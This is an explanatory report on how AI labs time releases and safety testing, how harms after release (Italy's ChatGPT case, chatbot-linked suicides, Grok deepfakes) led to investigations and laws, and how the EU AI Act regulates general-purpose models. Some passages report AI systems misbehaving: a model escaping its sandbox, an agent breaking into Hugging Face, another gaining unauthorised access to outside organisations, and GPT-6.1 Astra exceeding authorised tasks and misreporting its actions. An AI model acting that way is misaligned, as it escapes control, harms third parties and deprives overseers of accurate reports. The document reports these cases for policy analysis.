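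Both accounts can be true. A computer can repeat a known test overnight, so some of the time can be saved without reducing safety. Automation helps much less when people have to think of a danger that nobody has tested for, and the delayed discoveries in GPT-4 suggest that this takes time. METR, a non-profit that tests models, made a related complaint when OpenAI released its o3 model that month. It had examined o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and warned that better methods might reveal greater abilities.

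### Late reports from Google and xAI, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It published a report on the model's tests on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when members of the public were already using the model. Before the report came out, Google product manager Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety and would publish the report when the model became generally available.

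Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing a report on its safety testing. Researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a report dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

Both companies said they had done their tests, and a late report does not prove otherwise. Neither case shows that competition caused the delay, since writing a report costs little compared with training a model. But missing reports do weaken the pressures that Askell and colleagues describe, because customers and rivals cannot reward careful testing they cannot see. In the first weeks after these releases, when most of the attention comes, they had only the companies' word that the tests had been done.

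### Clauses about competitors

Several safety frameworks state that a company's precautions may depend on what its rivals do. The version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

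Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar exception. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further by dropping the earlier promise to stop training if safeguards fall behind. It also separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were moving ahead fast. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says that the company's use of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

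These clauses are based on marginal risk. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company that refuses them protects few people and loses customers. This argument works reasonably well for misuse but badly for the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because every poorly controlled model adds to that danger.

The clauses also allow one careless company to lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The most useful condition is that OpenAI must announce any change, because outsiders can then at least object.

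### Holding back in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Two of the largest companies then slowed down on their own, at least briefly.

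OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was testing it, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also cited early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. It expanded its monitoring, which required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin. But OpenAI soon resumed releases, launching GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

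Between those launches, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement would be hard to reach and noted that OpenAI was also short of computing power.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more persistent than its predecessor but did worse on two tests, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One measured whether it stayed within the task a user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as in users'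 hands (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is good evidence that a test result can stop a launch even in a close race, but weaker evidence that companies will make large sacrifices for safety. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a leading model to sell, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. Customers also have their own reasons not to want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so stopping the launch also made commercial sense. The decision was public and came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

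Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the first and longest part of training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had pushed pretraining back by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress on safety was too slow.

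Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily rule out.

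*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also argues that competition can raise standards. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks does little to show whether investors were reacting to the delay.

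The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much extra time the delay gives everyone else. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous abilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the model, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The figure is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. It does not measure how much the company can improve its own security in that time, which was the main purpose of the delay.

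The group expects more from a different promise in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If that rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay in reaching AI that far exceeds human ability. It found a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and about four months from a 60-day wait. Even the longer wait delays progress by only months because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

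## How harm from released products leads to investigations and new laws

Governments have written many of their AI rules in response to harm that appeared only after release. Usually, a company releases a product, somebody gets hurt, and a journalist, a researcher or a bereaved family makes the harm public. An authority then looks for an existing law it can apply, such as a data protection rule or a ban on unfair business practices. If none is adequate, legislators may write a new one.

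Many cases of harm never lead to investigations or new laws, sometimes because ordinary law is enough. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to review their existing powers, partly because the review shows where they need new ones.

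### How an event becomes a law

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, explained in a 1984 book why governments act on some problems and ignore others. He described three streams that flow more or less separately, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues summarise in *During Disaster* (2021). The streams are the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, including which party governs and what officials think the public wants. A new law becomes likely during what Kingdon called a window of opportunity, when a proposal is ready for a problem and politicians want to act.

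Statistics alone often fail to open the policy window. Kingdon thought problems also need a push, which may come from a "focusing event" such as a disaster. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, more precisely defined a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. It affects a particular place or community, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

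*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed the leading issues in their field. Changing the law is harder. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. School shootings attract at least as much attention but rarely lead to new laws, because each side promotes its own explanation and remedy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) adds that opponents of a new law often try to delay it until the alarm fades and people start to consider its cost.

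AI harms fit the definition only loosely. A death linked to a chatbot happens in private, and months may pass before anyone outside the family hears of it, usually through a lawsuit or a newspaper story. Sexual deepfakes are too common to count as rare. DeLeo and colleagues note that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change, and that windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, a pattern that fits AI better than the oil spill example does.

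### Italy and ChatGPT

When ChatGPT appeared, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could already apply the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges them. A small incident on 20 March 2023 drew the Garante's attention, when a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit cards.

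The Garante read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation. According to its later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), officials soon had wider concerns. OpenAI had not told people that it was training models on their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for the training. ChatGPT gave false information about real people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's rules excluded children under 13.

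On 30 March, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI said it believed it complied with the GDPR, but it switched ChatGPT off there. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI said on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned.

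Some of OpenAI's changes were real improvements. It published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data and gave Europeans a form for objecting. Other changes were weak. The new age check asked users for their date of birth but didn't verify it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, but OpenAI said it was still researching how to do that.

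The case continued for three more years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's data protection authority recognises OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders it to run a six-month public information campaign. It announces the fine on 20 December. |
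| 21 March 2025 | A court in Rome suspends the fine, provided that OpenAI guarantees the full amount. |
| 18 March 2026 | The same court annuls the decision. |

In a statement carried by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*, OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at "nearly twenty times the revenue we made in Italy" during the relevant period. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) decided only that the Garante was the wrong authority, and did not rule on the amount or on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads any cross-border case. OpenAI had no European base when it released ChatGPT, but it acquired one in Ireland three weeks after the Garante brought its charges. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish regulator.

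The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024. The judge replied that an authority would then have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it could investigate. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If so, a company could release a product across Europe, set up an office later and escape punishment for anything it did in between. Nobody has tested this in a higher court. No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

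The emergency order achieved more in a month than the fine did in the 16 months before the court annulled it. The order worked because ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers and the company wanted to keep its Italian users. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek's chatbot is still in place, but Italians can download DeepSeek's open weights anyway. The Rome judgment doesn't remove the emergency power, because the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection.

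The file also shows that OpenAI did little privacy work before the release. The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks before they begin high-risk uses of personal data. The first draft of the assessment OpenAI gave the Garante was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT came out.

### Chatbots and young people

The Garante worried in 2023 that ChatGPT would give children unsuitable answers. Concern about chatbots and children became a political issue in the United States after parents sued. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

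No US law dealt with chatbots of this kind, so Garcia relied on older laws on negligence and defective products. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the First Amendment question open.

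Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after confiding in ChatGPT for months. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. They also blamed the hurried launch of GPT-4o, claiming that OpenAI had cut safety testing to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The newspaper reports of hurried testing support part of the Raines' claim. It is much harder to show that longer testing would have changed these conversations, because the reported tests concerned other dangers and the failure the Raines describe developed over months of use.

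OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November, both before any regulator required the changes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' attention. The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee.

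California already had a bill. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Adam Raine died. In Kingdon's terms the proposal was ready when the second case arrived, in the last weeks of the legislative session. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user. Their operators must:

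- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- follow a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

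People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. This may prove the strongest part of the law, because a family no longer has to persuade a court that a chatbot counts as a defective product. The weakest part is the phrase about users "known" to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. AB 1043, which Newsom signed the same day, partly closes this gap by requiring operating systems and app stores to pass users' age ranges to apps from 2027.

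California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought this could amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. New York passed a law on AI companions as part of its state budget in May 2025, and it took effect that November. It requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026. In Congress, senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, which would bar AI companions for minors nationwide.

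### Sexual deepfakes

Fake sexual images were spreading within days of Stable Diffusion's leak in 2022, and later cases involving schoolgirls persuaded Congress to act. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn photographs of her into nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get the images removed, and succeeded after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. In January 2024 fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift were viewed tens of millions of times on X, which brought the problem to a wider audience.

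Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act that June. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the short deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking it.

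*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a journalist, Ko Narin, exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools in 2024. Public anger led to a government investigation of the messaging service Telegram and a law against possessing or even viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes.

The US act gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up their removal systems. The largest scandal came before that deadline, after X began offering a button in late December 2025 that let users alter any posted picture with Grok, whose maker, xAI, then owned X. Thousands of people used it to undress women in photographs, and some did the same to children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total is rough because the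 group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and could not tell how many of the people had consented.

X restricted the feature to paying customers on 9 January. Five days later it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot later that month still got sexualised images in most of their attempts. By then several governments had acted:

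| Date (2026) | Authority | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry | Gives X 72 hours to report on its safeguards | Conditions for platforms' immunity from liability for users' posts |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily block Grok | National rules on online content |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opens an investigation of X | Online Safety Act |
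| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation, followed two days later by a demand that xAI stop | State laws on sexual deepfakes and unfair business practices |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens formal proceedings against X | Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Search X's French offices | Criminal law |

All of these authorities could move within weeks because they relied on laws that had little to do with AI models as such. In Britain, Parliament had already made it a crime to create such images in a 2025 act, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026. The Garante (2026) reported that complaints about deepfakes had led it to issue a formal warning to people who made them with Grok, ChatGPT or the "nudify" service Clothoff.

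The scandal also exposed a gap in the Take It Down Act, which punishes people who publish these images and requires platforms to remove them, but doesn't cover the companies whose models make them. Each removal can take up to 48 hours, so victims can't keep up with a tool that makes a new image in seconds. The British government promised to outlaw nudification tools themselves, and the EU added a similar ban to its AI Act later in 2026. The US Senate voted in January for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make the images.

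### How typical these cases are

Cases that end in famous laws are a poor guide to what usually happens. Xiao and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-run collection of AI controversies. They used a language model to identify the actions that followed each incident, and the model agreed with human readers on 87% of the actions they checked.

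| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or person responsible made a public statement | 51% |
| Somebody investigated | 34% |
| Somebody sued | 17% |
| Somebody faced a penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| The developer changed the system's design | 11% |
| A law or an organisation's policy changed | 7% |
| Victims received compensation | 6% |
| The company discontinued the product or feature | 4% |

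The 7% figure overstates new legislation because it includes changes to companies' own policies, such as TikTok translating its privacy policy into Dutch. Governments and regulators took part in 54 of the 79 changes, or about 5% of all incidents. But one statute can address hundreds of incidents, and some laws came after the count ended. The data include Garcia's lawsuit, for example, but not SB 243, the law it helped to inspire.

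Larger collections exist, but their totals don't measure how much harm AI does. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and at least 1,480 by the time *The Law of Stop*, a legal study, appeared in September 2026. Popchanovska and colleagues took 7,027 entries from the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The two collections differ in content. When the researchers searched one article per entry for a response to an incident, they found none in 35% of the OECD entries, compared with 5% of those from the AI Incident Database.

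Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of reported AI incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous per use, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, so it overrepresents dramatic cases and misses minor ones. For self-driving cars, it lists 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. Reports reached it 170 days late on average. California, by contrast, requires companies testing such cars to report collisions and miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate per mile.

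Publicity can also lead to more publicity. A blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline citing a "study" that found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, use this example to warn that people are eager for firm claims that the data can't support.

### Do existing duties work when something goes wrong?

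Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, asked whether, after an AI system has caused harm, there is any evidence that companies met their duties under laws and standards. From 1,365 incidents in the AI Incident Database, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480. They used software to search the reports and the database's labels for signs that companies had met nine requirements drawn from the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk.

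The researchers found no sign of continuous monitoring by the company in 77.1% of incidents. Where the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. But in 57.5% of cases somebody eventually recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after outsiders had complained. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2% of those the public record contained too little information to judge.

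Mumtaz and colleagues call the first two results "non-compliance", which is too strong. The relevant duties in the AI Act did not yet apply when most of these incidents happened, many took place outside Europe, and the US framework is not binding. A news story may also leave out monitoring that took place. The near-total absence of privacy assessments (99.6%) has a similar explanation, since companies don't have to publish them. OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT became known because the Garante asked for information.

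Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light. Companies' true share is probably higher, because a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly never enters the database. But the pattern matches the three cases above, where the pressure came from news reports, lawsuits and angry users.

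The study also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents met the AI Act's monitoring standard at least in part, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run. A more basic problem is that their test for monitoring relies partly on how the incident was discovered, so an incident that a company found itself was always likely to pass. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much harm monitoring would prevent.

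### Why some harms lead to laws faster than others

Berry, Garcia and the Raines could tell legislators what had happened to them or their children. Birkland notes that the news media prominently cover events with vivid images and sympathetic victims, and children are among the most sympathetic. People harmed by AI otherwise have little say. In data from Xiao and colleagues, they appear mostly as protesters and plaintiffs, and almost never in decisions about compensation or new rules.

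Laws also pass more easily when the new harm resembles an existing crime. Most US states already punished people who shared real intimate photographs without consent, so Congress could extend the same idea to fake ones. It didn't have to define a frontier model or decide how to test one. Republicans and Democrats could both vote to protect children without agreeing on whether to regulate AI in general.

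The cost to companies probably matters as much, and publicity about harm seems to produce cheap remedies more readily than strong ones. Meta, Google and other large companies supported the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to do more of something they already do. SB 243 requires reminders, crisis referrals and reports, which chatbot companies can afford. AB 1064 addressed the same harm to the same sympathetic victims, but it could have taken away a large group of users, and Newsom vetoed it.

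Discrimination by software is often hard to detect. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software made the decision or how it treated other people. The unfairness shows up in statistics about thousands of applicants, so there is seldom a single event for the news to report. Existing law forbids discrimination, but someone has to prove it. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software turned him down, sued the company in February 2023. A judge did not let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim until May 2025.

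Politicians also disagree about algorithmic bias itself, in a way they don't about fake nudes of schoolgirls. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritizing cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory most useful against biased algorithms. It holds that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended them.

The laws that do pass tend to be weak or short-lived. New York City requires employers to publish audits of the AI systems they use in hiring, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it doesn't require them to fix any bias the audits find. Colorado went further in May 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature postponed the law, then repealed and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect (noted in the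 references of *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026). Incident reporting has helped reveal other harms, but it is less useful for algorithmic discrimination because people can't report an AI system's decision if they don't know the system made it.

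## How the European Union and China attached duties to the moment of release

Most authorities that dealt with deepfakes and chatbot deaths acted after a complaint or a news story. The European Union and China have also written rules that apply as soon as a company releases an AI product. Most of these duties begin when a company places a product on the market in the EU or offers a service to the public in China.

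### Release as a legal trigger

The EU took the approach of attaching duties to release from its product safety law, which treats toys and lifts the same way. Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that this means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot counts. For AI systems, duties can also begin with "putting into service", which happens when a company supplies a system directly to a customer for first use, or uses it itself in the EU.

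A launch is a useful trigger for regulators because it has a date, and because a foreign company that wants local customers has to accept local rules. Tying duties to launch also leaves researchers free to experiment. However, a company can avoid the duties by not launching. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models for images and text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main worry was data protection law, but a company can also avoid the AI Act's market rules by withholding a model.

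### A law about uses, and a model without one

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and listed others as high-risk, including hiring, credit and policing. Developers of high-risk systems would have to check their data, document their work and test for accuracy before selling them. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) contrasts software that screens job applicants, which would face strict duties, with a spam filter, which would not.

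A general-purpose model has no single use by which the law could classify its risk. The same chatbot can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants or discuss a patient's symptoms. Classifying it as high-risk because it can rank job applicants would subject the developer to the full set of duties even when people use it to write poems. If the law classified it as low-risk, the duties would fall on whichever small firm turned it into a hiring tool, and that firm could not inspect the training data. *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, a 2023 article, adds that nobody could predict the future risks of a system with so many users. It also raises a concern about "private risk ordering", in which companies settle among themselves who is responsible for which risk.

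Uuk disputes the common criticism that ChatGPT caught the EU by surprise. He says that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned about general-purpose AI in August 2021. Slovenia raised the subject that November, while it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and France developed it in 2022. Uuk helped to shape the final provisions and has an interest in defending them, but the dates support his account.

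| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | No separate rules |
| Council's position, 6 December 2022 | Some high-risk duties, with the details left to a later act; a developer could escape them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions |
| Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | Duties for every foundation model before release, including open-weight models: reduce foreseeable risks, check the data, test the model and register it |
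| Paper by France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Agreement, 8 December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; safety duties only for the most capable |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, so governments must have settled most of it beforehand. The text was weak because a developer could avoid the duties with a sentence in its instructions, as long as the sentence was written in good faith. The European Parliament demanded much more half a year later, when millions of people were using chatbots. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. This broadly fits Uuk's account, since legislators already knew about the gap but had felt little pressure to close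 it.

France, Germany and Italy almost removed the new duties in the last weeks of negotiations. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology, and that developers should publish descriptions of their models under codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Under the compromise, Parliament got binding duties with fines. The three governments got a much shorter list of companies subject to the safety rules, and a code that would supply the details.

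CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, describes the outcome as a parallel regime for models, added to a law designed for systems used in a particular context. The rules for high-risk uses also stayed in the law, although the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and later.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give other firms the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the copyright and summary duties.

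The Act adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Developers of these models, whether open or closed, must test them (including by trying to provoke harmful outputs), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single calculations such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

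training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the safety duties apply.

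The threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures training computation better than ability. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of its R1 model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the same formula, because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. That is about a third of the operations that trigger the presumption, yet R1 competed with some of the best American models in January 2025.

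The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results and number of business users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act builds uncertainty into the law because "systemic risk" can stretch to fit many situations. That description is fair, but a precise list of dangers written in 2023 would have dated quickly and would probably have barely covered AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

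### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply until official standards exist. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft it, according to Uuk. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter applies well before a model's launch. Its signatories promise to assess the model throughout development and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also prepare a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The weak point is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them, though the AI Office can challenge the result.

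More than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to find another way to show that it complies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

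The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

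The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and to use its formal powers when talks are not enough. It had held such talks with developers since 2025. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

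Two incidents that summer made the requests urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

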